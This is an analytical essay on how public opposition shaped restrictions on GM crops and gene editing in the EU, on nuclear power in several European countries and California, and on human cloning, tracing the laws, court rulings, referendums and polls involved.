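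Until 2015, governments had almost no way under EU law to stop farmers growing an approved crop without evidence that it was dangerous. Governments whose voters objected to patents, monocultures or the unnaturalness of GM crops therefore presented those objections as safety claims, although safety was the one ground on which the scientific evidence was against them.

### The trade case

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina, all large exporters of GM crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO members have agreed to base any restriction of food or plants for health reasons on a scientific risk assessment, and not to delay approvals without good reason.

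The panel that heard the case reported in September 2006. It found that the EU had operated a general moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, which the EU denied, and that this had caused "undue delay". It also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications the complainants had listed, and ruled against nine bans in six countries (Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg). WTO members may restrict a product provisionally when there is too little evidence to assess the risk, but the six governments could not rely on this exception because the EU's own scientific committees had already assessed the products and cleared them.

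People on both sides took the ruling to mean more than it did. The panel objected to delay and to bans without a risk assessment, and a slow but functioning system of case-by-case approval would have met both objections. It did not decide whether GM products are safe, whether they are equivalent to conventional products under trade law, or whether the EU may require approval before sale. Nor did it judge the 2003 labelling and traceability rules, which the complainants had not challenged.

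Little changed in practice. The EU did not appeal the ruling, and it had already restarted approvals. The Commission tried to make Austria and Hungary lift their bans, but a large majority of ministers voted against this in March 2009. Canada and Argentina settled, and the United States put its request to retaliate on hold. The restriction survived a clear defeat in international law because the governments that would have had to comply did not want to, and the countries that won did not think enforcing the ruling was worth a trade war.

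### Seventeen countries opt out

Approvals for cultivation remained stalled for years. In 2010 the Commission approved a GM potato for industrial starch, the first crop it had cleared for European fields since 1998, but the manufacturer withdrew it two years later. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 member states opposed a new insect-resistant maize. They fell short of the weighted majority needed to reject it, so the Commission was legally required to approve it.

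A directive of March 2015 let each country restrict the cultivation of a GM crop that the EU had approved. A government could justify a restriction on grounds of land use, farm policy, social and economic effects, or the wish to keep GM material out of other products, but its reasons could not contradict EFSA's risk assessment. Governments could therefore restrict a crop without arguing that it was dangerous. During a transitional period that ended in October 2015, 17 countries, along with Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Belgian region of Wallonia, asked companies to exclude their territory from cultivation, and the companies did not object.

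The directive applied only to growing GM crops. In April 2015 the Commission proposed a similar opt-out for imported GM food and feed, but Parliament rejected it in October by 577 votes to 75. Many members feared it would harm the single market and livestock farmers who depended on imported soya.

As a result, the EU grows very little GM maize and no other GM crop, but imports a lot of GM feed. The maize is an insect-resistant variety that the Commission approved in 1998. Spain grows nearly all of it and Portugal the rest. In 2023 it covered under 50,000 hectares, about a third of the area in 2013. The EU imports about 30 million tonnes of soya beans and soya meal a year, mostly from Brazil, Argentina and the United States, where more than nine-tenths of the crop is GM. European pigs and chickens eat it, and shops sell the meat without a GM label, though some producers in Germany and Austria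 advertise GM-free feed. The public got its way on growing GM crops and on GM ingredients in food, where restrictions cost farmers and shoppers little, but not on feed, where they would have cost a lot and shoppers did not see the product.

### Gene editing gets its own law

The Court of Justice of the EU next extended the restrictions in July 2018, when it ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the same rules as first-generation GM crops. The 2001 directive on GM organisms exempted mutagenesis, which changes a plant's own DNA without adding any from elsewhere. Breeders had done this for decades with radiation and chemicals, but by the 2010s they could do it far more precisely with gene-editing tools such as CRISPR, which cut DNA at a chosen place. The court agreed with Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and several other groups that the exemption should not cover the new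 methods.

Many plant scientists thought it absurd to apply the GM laws to gene-edited plants, since a breeder could produce a similar mutation with radiation and sell the plant without GM approval. National governments asked the Commission for a study, which it published in 2021. The study concluded that the GM laws were unfit for these plants, partly because a laboratory often cannot tell an edited plant from one that mutated naturally, so inspectors cannot rely on tests to check labels. In July 2023 the Commission proposed a separate law for plants made with some of these methods, which the EU calls new genomic techniques (NGTs).

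Parliament and the member states spent almost three years on the rules for plants made with new genomic techniques (NGTs), and patents were as contentious as safety. In February 2024, according to Managing IP's *European Parliament backs ban on patents for NGT plants*, members voted by 307 to 263, with 41 abstentions, for a version that would have banned patents on all NGT plants. They also wanted the products labelled. In December 2025, negotiators for Parliament, the Council (which represents the national governments) and the Commission reached a deal that left out both the patent ban and the general labelling requirement.

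The Council adopted the text on 21 April 2026. Eighteen countries voted in favour, representing 66.59% of the EU's population according to Inf'OGM, a French news service critical of GM crops. The threshold is 65%, so the text would have failed if any supporting country with more than about seven million people, such as Portugal or Sweden, had withdrawn its support. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts text governing use of new genomic techniques* lists six governments against (Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia) and three abstentions (Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany). Austria objected that dropping risk assessment for a class of plants broke the precautionary principle and that consumers had a right to know what they were buying.

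On 17 June Parliament approved the text unchanged. By then, amending it required a majority of all members, not just of those voting. A final attempt to reopen the patent question failed (Bosse, 2026, *EU Parliament rejects last-minute patent amendments and passes NGT Regulation*).

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) sorts plants by what has changed in their genes. The older laws were based on how the breeder made the change, and the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) calls this a significant shift. A category 1 plant has only changes that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, within limits on their size and number. Plants with more genome copies are allowed more changes in total, so bread wheat may have more than barley. Every other plant made with these techniques falls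 into category 2. First-generation GM crops, which carry genes from species they could not have crossed with, stay under the old laws.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | First-generation GM crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Officials check that the plant qualifies | Risk assessment and authorisation | Risk assessment and authorisation |
| GM label on food | No | Yes | Yes |
| Label on seed | "NGT-1" and an identification number | GM label | GM label |
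| Can a country ban cultivation? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can organic farmers use it? | No | No | No |

EFSA or a national authority has 30 working days to say whether a plant meets the category 1 criteria. Once officials confirm that it does, GM law no longer applies to it. If the plant's composition has changed enough to affect nutrition or toxicity, the EU's rules on novel foods still require a safety assessment. Conventional crosses of a category 1 plant need no further check. Organic farmers may not use category 1 seed, but they will not lose their organic status if some is present by accident.

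A plant that tolerates a herbicide or produces a known insecticide falls into category 2, however small the genetic change. The lawmakers' stated reasons concede that herbicide-tolerant plants can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique". A conventional breeder can produce such a plant without facing the category 2 rules. Putting these plants in category 2 therefore makes little sense as a judgement about gene editing, and better sense as a response to the complaint about farming practice, which no finding on food safety could resolve.

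Critics of corporate control won fewer concessions. Breeders can still patent NGT plants, except for traits or sequences that occur in nature or arise by biological means, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026). Anyone seeking category 1 status must declare the relevant patents, and the Commission must list them in a public database. The law otherwise relies on a voluntary code of conduct on licensing, an expert group, and a study of the effects of patents a year after the first products reach the market. If the study finds serious barriers for breeders or farmers, the Commission is to propose binding rules "where appropriate". Arche Noah, a seed-saving group quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *NGT vote*, pointed out that Parliament had given up both of its 2024 demands.

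Supporters of the technology were not entirely happy either. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists the organic ban, the excluded traits and the lack of any route for gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms among the law's remaining limits.

According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, and until then the old GM rules cover every NGT plant. In the meantime the Commission has to decide what evidence applicants must supply, build the database and oversee the code of conduct. Opponents are challenging the regulation in court. The campaign site GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that two cases appeared on the EU courts' website in September 2026, one from the Slovak government and one from a German association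 of organic plant breeders and its allies. The Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, told reporters that he was worried about people's health and that the whole thing was about business, according to Týden's *Fico* (2026). There has been a similar dispute in England, which is outside the EU. In June 2026 the High Court found that ministers had not properly assessed the impact of part of England's looser gene-editing rules, as FarmingUK's *Gene-edited food labelling row returns after court ruling* (2026) reports.

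### Did Europeans change their minds?

There is no sign that European attitudes to first-generation GM food had softened by 2010, the last year of the trend series. That year, 27% of people with an opinion thought it should be encouraged. Support was lower than in 1996 in every older member state except Austria, where it had started at 22%. The 2003 rules on first-generation GM crops are now in their third decade and haven't loosened either. GMWatch's *Review 606*, from October 2026, acknowledges that the industry has not managed to roll back the restrictions on existing GM crops.

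Europeans may not have needed to change their minds about the plants that the 2026 law frees. In the 2010 survey, eight years before the court ruling, 55% of people with an opinion supported the cisgenic apple. When people with no opinion are included, 46% were in favour and 38% against. Respondents were also told that the apple would need fewer pesticides, which probably raised support a little, because an apple with the same benefit but a gene from another species got 33%, six points more than GM food in general. And 57% still called the cisgenic apple unnatural. Even so, many Europeans had long drawn roughly the same line as the regulation, between a plant's own gene pool and genes from elsewhere.

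In 2010, nobody asked whether people would accept such an apple without a label, a risk assessment or their country's right to refuse it.

Most recent polls that ask about deregulation come from campaigners. The campaign group Ekō commissioned one from YouGov in Denmark, and its *Poll* (2025) at least includes the wording. In October 2025, 82% of 1,022 Danes agreed that the EU should drop its plans to deregulate and keep strict rules on GM products, for the sake of food safety, the environment and consumers' right to choose. The statement gave these three reasons to agree and none to disagree. An introduction told people that the law required labels on GM food and that the Commission was thinking of reducing the rules for "new GMO-products", without explaining how those differed from the old ones. A neutral question would very likely have found less agreement, but probably not a majority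 for removing labels, since labelling is among the most popular restrictions.

In the same poll, 84% of Danes did not know that their government backed the change, even though Denmark was chairing the Council's negotiations at the time. The subject was drawing much less public attention. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey for EFSA, 27% of people picked GM ingredients from a list of possible food worries, well behind antibiotic residues in meat (44%) and pesticide residues (39%). Ministers no longer faced the angry public of 1999. The organised pressure had also shifted. Euroseeds' *Coalition of 30 agri-food organisations welcomes adoption of EU NGT Regulation* (2026) shows how much of the farming and food business backed the law.

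Governments also don't appear to have voted in line with national opinion, judging by the 2010 figures. All five countries that declared the halt in 1999 voted for the 2026 regulation. Support for the cisgenic apple had averaged 58% in the 18 countries that voted for the regulation and 57% in the six that voted against. Luxembourg, where support was lowest in the EU (35%), voted for it, and Hungary, where support was 70%, voted against. Opinion may have changed in sixteen years, so this evidence is weak, but it doesn't suggest that ministers were following their voters.

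On the whole, the law changed without a similar change in public opinion. It moved towards a distinction many people already made about the technique itself, but it probably went further on labels and risk checks than most of them would have chosen.

Few of these foods have reached shoppers yet. Supermarkets began dropping GM ingredients in 1998, more than a year before the five ministers blocked approvals, and they could do the same again. The "NGT-1" label on seed bags is meant to help growers and processors trace the new plants and avoid them, so a chain that wants to advertise bread without edited wheat after 2028 should be able to find the flour.

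## What happened to nuclear power where voters or protesters stopped it?

Nuclear power was already a large industry when much of the public turned against it, whereas European governments restricted GM crops before farmers had planted many of them. In 1979 utilities were running more than 200 reactors worldwide and building many more, so opponents had to stop projects that companies or taxpayers had largely paid for. They succeeded through referendums in Austria, Sweden, Italy and Switzerland, and through protest and party politics in Germany. All of these countries except Austria have since loosened their restrictions at some point or are trying to.

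### Experts and the public in the 1980s

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, in which part of a reactor core melted, made many Americans warier of nuclear power. Most experts still supported it. Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power* (1983), reported an October 1980 survey of people who made or influenced American nuclear policy. They wrote to 472 company heads, bankers, regulators, members of Congress, scientists and activists, and 274 replied. Of the outside experts, 95% supported nuclear power and 69% wanted to develop it rapidly. In a companion survey of 279 energy scientists, the figures were 95% and 70%. About four in five of the members of Congress who replied supported nuclear power, but few replied. All twelve leaders of environmental and anti-nuclear groups wanted to halt development immediately.

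These figures probably overstate how much scientists in general agreed. Some of the outside experts worked for firms that served the industry. Cohen and Lichter also suggested that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, might have become a promoter of the companies it regulated.

Scientists as a whole were somewhat less enthusiastic. *The Scientific Consensus on Nuclear Power Plant Safety One Year After Chernobyl* (Bisconti, 2021) describes two surveys from 1987, a year after a reactor explosion in Soviet Ukraine spread fallout across Europe. In one, 72% of 500 scientists from a professional directory rated the safety of nuclear plants at five or more on a seven-point scale. In the other, a survey of *Scientific American* subscribers, 65% of scientists and 69% of engineers did. *Politics and scientific expertise*, a study of 1,011 scientists and engineers, found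 that life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did.

American polls in the 1980s usually found a majority against building more nuclear plants. The gap between energy scientists and the public was probably around 50 points, but this is only an estimate because the two groups were asked different questions. Pew measured a gap of 20 points in 2014, although it surveyed scientists of every discipline.

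In *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, Rothman and Lichter (1987) argued that for some elite groups, worry about the risks of new technology was partly a substitute for deeper criticism of American society. The 1980 survey gives this some support. The activists thought environmental, social and moral considerations should guide nuclear policy, while nearly everyone else put technical and economic ones first. But ideology can influence supporters too, and it is a weak explanation for the fears of ordinary people, many of whom had no objection to American society and did not want to live near a reactor.

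Experts agreed less about whether nuclear power would be profitable. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where support was nearly unanimous, only 28% expected nuclear fission to make a major contribution to American energy by 2000, and only about half of those in the industry did. American utilities had ordered no plants since the Three Mile Island accident and had cancelled many earlier orders. Growth in electricity demand had slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates were high, and utilities had begun cancelling orders several years before the accident. Cohen and Lichter attributed the decline in orders mainly to activists and sympathetic journalists, who had acquired "a kind of veto power", but that is at best part of the explanation. Executives who praised nuclear power in a questionnaire but ordered no reactors probably thought it was safe and doubted that it was a good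 investment.

### California's waste condition

American opponents of nuclear power never won a national ban, but they won restrictions in several states. In June 1976, Californians rejected Proposition 15, which would have limited both new and existing nuclear plants, by about two to one. Just before the vote, state legislators had passed milder laws, partly to persuade people that the proposition was unnecessary. One of these laws bars new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission finds that the federal government has approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently.

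Two Californian utilities challenged the law, arguing that Congress had left the regulation of nuclear power to the federal government. In April 1983 the Supreme Court held in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* that only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, so a state cannot block a reactor because it thinks the reactor dangerous. But states kept their long-standing power to decide whether they needed a new power station and whether its electricity would be affordable, because Congress had not taken it away.

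California defended its law by arguing that if nobody could dispose of spent fuel, storage pools would fill up, plants might have to shut, and customers would pay for it. The court accepted this as an economic purpose and upheld the law. It declined to investigate whether legislators had really been concerned about radiation, partly because motives are hard to establish and partly because a state could refuse to license a plant on economic grounds anyway.

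EU law pushed opponents of GM crops to present their other objections as safety concerns. A US state worried about reactor safety has the opposite incentive, to talk about cost instead.

The United States still has no permanent disposal site for high-level waste, so the condition still applies. In 2022 California legislators voted to keep the state's last nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon, open beyond its planned closure in 2025, but kept the moratorium on new plants. Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia repealed similar laws between 2016 and 2022.

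### What voters in four European countries decided

| Vote | What was on the ballot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, November 1978 | A law allowing the country's first nuclear plant to open | 50.5% against |
| Sweden, March 1980 | Three versions of a phase-out | 18.9%, 39.1% and 38.7% |
| Italy, November 1987 | Repeal of three rules that helped the industry | 72% to 81% for repeal |
| Switzerland, September 1990 | A ten-year halt to new plants | 54.5% for |
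| Switzerland, September 1990 | A phase-out of nuclear power | 52.9% against |
| Italy, June 2011 | Repeal of rules allowing new plants | 94% for repeal |
| Switzerland, November 2016 | Closure of each plant after 45 years | 54% against |
| Switzerland, May 2017 | An energy law that bans new plants | 58% for |

The Austrian plant was already finished at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, supported it and called the referendum expecting to win. He lost by about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, and some conservatives who had nothing against the plant probably voted no to get rid of him. The margin was small enough that such votes could have decided the result, so it doesn't show that most Austrians opposed nuclear power itself. Kreisky stayed on, and his party won a larger majority the following year.

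Thomas, Swaton and colleagues (1980), in *Nuclear Energy*, measured the gap between officials and the public before the vote. They asked 224 members of the public and 40 senior civil servants, virtually all those in the ministry who worked on energy, how strongly they believed 39 statements about nuclear power, such as that it raises the standard of living. The officials were significantly more favourable to nuclear power. The groups differed mainly over two kinds of risk. The public associated nuclear power much more strongly with dangers that people had not consented to and could not control, and the officials were more certain that it did not pollute air and water. The researchers interviewed the public before a series of government debates in 1976 and 1977 and the officials afterwards, so the debates may account for some of the difference.

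Five weeks later the officials answered the questionnaire again, as if they were a typical supporter or opponent. They reproduced the public's overall attitudes fairly well but underestimated how much anxiety about accidents counted against nuclear power, even among its supporters. The referendum was decided by 30,000 votes, so a government that relied on their advice could easily have misjudged its chances.

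A few weeks after the referendum, parliament unanimously banned nuclear power. The owners kept Zwentendorf in working order for years, hoping the country would reverse the ban. In 1985 an attempt in parliament to reopen the question fell short of the required two-thirds majority. Chernobyl ended any prospect of a reversal, and in 1999 parliament wrote the ban into a constitutional law.

Sweden's 1980 referendum gave voters no option to keep nuclear power for good. Under Line 1 and Line 2, Sweden would finish the plants under construction, run up to twelve reactors, and phase them out at a pace that protected jobs and living standards. Line 2 also called for public ownership of large power plants. Line 3 would have stopped the expansion and closed the six working reactors within ten years. Almost 97% of voters chose some kind of phase-out, but 58% chose one that would first let the number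 of reactors double. Parliament set 2010 as the end date, then dropped it in 1997. The government forced only two reactors to close, both at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen, in 1999 and 2005. Utilities closed four more between 2015 and 2020 because they were losing money.

In 1987, Italian voters repealed a power to override local councils when choosing reactor sites, payments to towns that hosted plants, and the state electricity company's right to join nuclear projects abroad. The ballot did not include a question on closing the country's plants. But the vote came a year and a half after Chernobyl, and politicians understood the result as a rejection of nuclear power in general. They were very likely right. Italy closed its last two working plants in 1990.

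Silvio Berlusconi's government later tried to bring nuclear power back. Campaigners had already secured a referendum on its plans when an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. In June, 94% of voters chose repeal, but that figure exaggerates the opposition. An Italian referendum of this kind fails unless more than half the electorate takes part, so supporters of nuclear power had good reason to stay at home. Turnout was about 55%, so roughly half of all registered voters chose repeal. Some of them turned out because of another question on the ballot, about a law that could have helped Berlusconi avoid standing trial.

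The Swiss have voted on nuclear power more often than anyone else. They narrowly rejected an anti-nuclear initiative in 1979 and turned down two more in 2003. Over four decades they have sometimes agreed to stop new plants, but they have always refused to shut working ones by a fixed date. The law they approved in 2017 bans new plants and lets existing ones run for as long as they are safe. It also included subsidies for renewable energy and targets for saving energy, so the 58% who supported it were voting on much more than reactors.

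### Germany's exits and extension

Germany has never held a national referendum on nuclear power. Its anti-nuclear movement became famous in 1975, when thousands of people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a village in the south-west. The utility eventually gave up the project. The Green Party, which grew partly out of this movement, entered the national parliament in 1983 and the government in 1998, as the junior partner of the Social Democrats.

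In 2002 the German government passed a law that banned new plants and capped the electricity that each existing reactor could still produce, equivalent to a working life of about 32 years. The utilities had agreed to an end date in return for being allowed to operate undisturbed until then. In 2010 a centre-right coalition under Angela Merkel kept the ban on new plants but extended the lives of the existing ones by an average of twelve years.

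Germany's extension of its reactors' operating lives had been in force for three months when the Fukushima accident happened in March 2011. Within days Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended it and ordered the oldest reactors to shut temporarily. At the end of March her party lost Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens. On 30 June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to keep eight reactors closed and to shut the remaining nine by the end of 2022.

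Merkel had asked two bodies for advice. The government's Reactor Safety Commission, made up of technical specialists, found that German plants were better protected against floods and power cuts than Fukushima had been. An ethics commission of politicians, academics, church leaders and industrialists, which included no nuclear engineers, recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. Its members accepted that the accident had changed how people saw the risk of German reactors, but not the risk itself. Of all the decisions on nuclear power, Germany's phase-out comes closest to a government knowingly putting public judgement above technical advice. The utilities went to the constitutional court, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion.

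Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 cut off most of Germany's gas imports just as the last three reactors were due to close. In August, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 15% of Germans wanted to close the plants on schedule, 41% wanted to run them for a few months longer, and another 41% wanted to use nuclear power in the long term. The government, which again included the Greens, let the reactors run for an extra three and a half months. They shut on 15 April 2023. That week, 59% of respondents to another ARD poll called the decision wrong and 34% called it right.

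### The reversals

Sweden was the first to start lifting its restrictions. In 2009 the Centre Party, which had led the opposition to nuclear power in the 1970s, dropped its objection to new reactors as part of a deal with its centre-right coalition partners. The following year parliament voted 174 to 172 to let utilities replace old reactors at existing sites. After the 2022 election a new right-wing government changed the national target from 100% renewable to 100% fossil-free electricity, and from January 2024 it abolished both the cap of ten reactors and the rule that confined them to existing sites. Polls commissioned by the industry found that support for building new reactors reached a majority in 2022.

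In Italy, Giorgia Meloni's government approved a bill to bring back nuclear power in October 2025, and the Senate gave it final passage on 23 September 2026 by 81 votes to 51, with seven abstentions. Her energy minister justified it by citing volatile energy markets, dependence on fossil fuels and climate targets, according to World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026). There is less evidence that Italians have changed their minds. World Nuclear News, an industry news service, reports that opinion has become more favourable, but the poll it cites, from June 2021, found only a third in favour of reconsidering nuclear energy. That was before the war in Ukraine, and support may well have grown since. Still, both governments that tried to bring nuclear power back were on the right.

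The Swiss reversal is still under way. In 2024 centre-right parties and business groups submitted a popular initiative to amend the constitution to allow any climate-friendly source of electricity. The government responded with a narrower proposal to delete the ban from the nuclear energy law. The upper house of parliament approved this in the spring of 2026 and the lower house in June. Opponents of a new Swiss law can force a vote on it by collecting 50,000 signatures. They collected 131,793, according to their alliance, Nein zu neuen AKW (*Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027*, 2026). On 28 October the government set the vote for 28 February 2027.

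Energy minister Albert Rösti cited a "paradigm change in the energy situation" (S&P Global, 2024). Switzerland had committed to net-zero emissions by 2050 since the 2017 vote, and he argued that it could no longer count on new gas plants or imported electricity. Electric heating and electric cars will raise demand while the existing reactors approach the end of their lives. Swissinfo's *Switzerland edges toward lifting ban on new nuclear plants* also cites the war in Ukraine and, in 2026, an energy crunch caused by conflict in the Middle East. Rösti's People's Party led the losing campaign against the energy law in 2017, but he has run the energy ministry since 2023.

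Swiss public opinion has moved less than the politics. An online poll in September 2024 found 53% in favour of lifting the ban, according to World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026). In a survey of 1,015 voters in March and April 2026, 50% supported lifting it and 44% opposed it, according to *Atomkraft*, by the Swiss public broadcaster SRF. The two polls used different methods, so the lower figure does not prove a decline, but there is no sign of a rise. Support for the broader initiative grew from 46% to 55% in a year. For the first time since the series began in 2022, half the respondents preferred one new nuclear plant to many new renewable installations.

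The association of Swiss electricity companies, which commissioned the 2026 poll, has since joined the campaign for a yes vote. The poll's margin of error was about three points, so the outcome remains open. The political scientist Urs Bieri, whose institute conducted the survey, told SRF that people worry both that renewables may not be enough and that nuclear power may not be safe, and that the country is split in half, as it was in the past.

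The Centre Party is similarly divided. Most of its members in the upper house voted to lift the ban, but on 28 November its delegates decided by 134 to 85 to recommend voting no, as Südostschweiz's *Die Mitte will keine neuen Atomkraftwerke zulassen* reports. Delegates in favour of lifting the ban pointed to rising electricity use, partly from data centres. Gerhard Pfister, a former party leader, argued that with elections in 2027 voters should be able to recognise the party's long-standing position. Its minister Doris Leuthard had led Switzerland's move away from nuclear power after Fukushima.

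### Why these countries and not Austria?

The war in Ukraine can explain only part of the recent reversals. Sweden allowed new reactors in 2010, Germany extended the lives of its old ones the same year, and Berlusconi had tried to revive Italy's nuclear industry even earlier. Climate targets and energy prices were already part of the debate. The war made dependence on imported gas look much more dangerous, and it probably made support for nuclear power, which had divided voters, a position that governments could defend to most of them.

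Right-leaning parties carried out the Swedish, Italian and German reversals. They have also led the Swiss one, though the same four parties have shared the Swiss government since before the 2017 vote. But the parties in power do not fully explain nuclear policy, because Merkel's coalition extended the lives of German reactors and then closed them. A shift in public opinion is not enough on its own either. In April 2023 Germans opposed the closure of their last reactors by a wide margin, but the government closed them anyway, because giving up their party's founding cause would have done its Green members serious political damage.

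Austria faced nearly all the same pressures. It has a climate target, it relied heavily on Russian gas, its electricity prices rose in 2022, and right-leaning parties have often governed it. Yet its ban has held for 48 years, and no major party campaigns to lift it. The most plausible explanation is that Austria never had an operating nuclear industry. Sweden and Switzerland still had reactors supplying around 30% of their electricity, along with companies, workers and towns that depended on them, and most people there were used to living with them. In the 2026 Swiss survey, 79% wanted to keep the existing plants running as long as they were safe. Austria also gets most of its electricity from hydropower. Italy fits this explanation less well, since it had closed all its plants by 1990, but it kept engineering firms that work on reactors abroad, and its government presented the 2026 law partly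 as industrial policy.

### Permission without a builder

Italy's law to end its nuclear ban authorises no reactor and names no site. It gives the government twelve months to write decrees on which types of plant to allow, how to license companies, and where they may build, according to *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026), an explainer from the Italian fact-checking site Pagella Politica. Four environmental groups called the law an empty box. The minister has suggested that the first plants could start up in 2033 or 2034, but the small modular reactors he is counting on are still in development. Italy has also failed for years to build a national store for its existing radioactive waste, because none of the places that officials judged suitable has agreed to host it.

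In Switzerland the companies that would have to build new nuclear plants have shown little interest. When the government announced its change of course in 2024, Axpo, which runs the country's oldest reactors, told S&P Global that the financial, regulatory and political risks were too high and that a new plant would take at least 20 years. The head of Alpiq, another nuclear operator, said the question of building was "not even being asked". Both companies still favoured lifting the ban as a matter of principle, and both belong to the alliance campaigning for a yes vote.

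So does BKW, a utility in Bern that closed its own reactor at Mühleberg in 2019. Its head of production, Margarita Aleksieva, warned against high hopes for new reactors in an October 2026 interview, *Ein neues AKW? «Nicht realistisch»* (Vuichard and Rosch, 2026). *BKW-Chef* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive said in December that it would have kept Mühleberg running if it had known how the geopolitical situation would change. These positions are compatible because an old reactor that is already paid for produces cheap electricity, whereas a new one in Switzerland would cost 15 to 25 billion francs by Swissinfo's estimate. Swissinfo's experts think private investors would not finance a new reactor without state help. *Studie zeigt* (Hubacher, 2026) reports that a study by ETH Zurich and the Paul Scherrer Institute, a national research centre, also found that new plants would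 not be profitable under present conditions.

The Swiss campaign Nein zu neuen AKW still warns of a meltdown in a densely populated country, but in its statement on the vote it puts the cost and the utilities' own doubts ahead of the danger. In the 1980s, opponents of nuclear power mostly argued with engineers about safety, and the engineers largely agreed with one another. The Swiss opponents are arguing partly about money, and on that subject they can quote the industry.

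Sweden has done the most to address the cost of new reactors. In 2025 its parliament approved state loans and guaranteed prices for them, so taxpayers and electricity customers will carry much of the risk that private investors declined to take. Germany's phase-out is the hardest to reverse, because the utilities have been dismantling their plants and have said they do not want to restart them.

If Swiss voters lift the ban on new nuclear plants in February 2027, several stages would remain before one could open. In ProClim's *What factors influence the construction of new nuclear power plants in Switzerland?*, Jochen Markard, a researcher at ETH Zurich and co-author of a report on the country's nuclear prospects, lists them: a decision on an electricity agreement with the EU, which would provide backup when a large plant fails; a law to subsidise construction; a commitment from investors;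 a general licence; a building permit; and construction. If nothing goes wrong, he expects a plant to start up in 2050 at the earliest. Opponents could call referendums on both the subsidy law and the general licence, so voters could have two more chances to stop the first plant.

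## Do human cloning and stem cell research fit the pattern?

Cloning and stem cell research fit the pattern only in part. Politicians and pollsters often treated three different things as one: making a cloned baby, making a cloned embryo for research, and doing research on embryos left over from fertility treatment. Scientists and the public agreed about cloned babies but, at least in some polls, disagreed about cloned embryos for research. Most of the public sided with the scientists on leftover embryos, so majority opinion doesn't explain the limits on that research.

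To clone an animal, a scientist removes the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's DNA, from an egg and replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell, such as a skin cell. If the egg begins to divide, it becomes an embryo with almost the same DNA as the donor of the body cell. In human reproductive cloning, a doctor would place that embryo in a woman's womb. In research cloning, the scientist grows the embryo in a dish for about five days and then removes its inner cells, which destroys the embryo. The inner cells are embryonic stem cells, which can keep dividing and turn into any type of cell in the body. Scientists hoped to use them to grow replacement tissue that a patient's immune system would not reject, because it would carry the patient's DNA.

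Researchers can also get embryonic stem cells without cloning. An American team first isolated human ones in 1998 from embryos that couples had donated after fertility treatment, and most later work has used the same source. People who think it wrong to destroy an embryo will oppose both kinds of research, but those who object only to copying people need not oppose either.

### A ban that almost everyone wanted

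The birth of Dolly the sheep became public in February 1997. In a poll from the same month, CNN/Time's *America* (1997), 93% of Americans thought cloning humans was a bad idea and 69% said the possibility scared them. Gallup found that 88% called it morally wrong that year, and in May 2001 that 88% thought it should not be allowed. Opinion has barely changed in almost thirty years. In Gallup's May 2026 poll, 86% called cloning humans morally wrong, close to the 89% who said the same of extramarital affairs (Zeale, 2026).

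Scientific bodies also opposed reproductive cloning. In January 2002, a panel of the American National Academies recommended a US ban with substantial penalties, and in 2003 more than 60 science academies from around the world called for bans everywhere. These are statements by institutions, not surveys of scientists, so nobody can calculate the gap between expert and public opinion from them, but any gap must have been small.

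The experts and the public opposed human cloning for somewhat different reasons. The National Academies panel objected mainly to the danger for the woman and the fetus. The Scottish team had used 277 eggs to get one lamb, and cloned animals often developed abnormally. The panel wanted the government to reconsider the ban after five years if there was compelling new evidence of safety and a national debate justified it. In the CNN/Time poll, 74% of Americans believed that human cloning was against God's will. Better safety data would not answer that objection, so the two groups might disagree if cloning ever became safe.

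Governments moved quickly to ban human cloning. In January 1998, less than a year after the news about Dolly, the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, opened a protocol to its bioethics convention for signature. The protocol prohibits creating a person who is genetically identical to another, living or dead, but it binds only the countries that ratify it. Japan, Australia, Canada and France, among others, passed their own bans over the next few years.

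Britain had regulated embryos since 1990, but in November 2001 the High Court ruled that the law did not cover cloned embryos because they were not created by fertilisation. Parliament passed an emergency ban on reproductive cloning within about three weeks. It repealed that ban in 2008 because it had written a broader one into the main law on embryos.

No government appears to have repealed a ban in order to let anyone clone a baby. A few American states set end dates for theirs. Louisiana's ban expired in July 2003 and Rhode Island's was due to expire in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006). Elsewhere, bans have spread. The World Economic Forum (2017) still listed China and the United States as countries without a legal prohibition, but China amended its criminal law in 2021 to make implanting a cloned human embryo a crime.

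Bans on reproductive cloning have never been seriously tested. Experts agree with them, no industry depends on cloned babies, and nobody has shown that the procedure would work. According to Pew Research Center, nobody has ever cloned a human being. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, announced the birth of a cloned girl in December 2002 but never produced proof.

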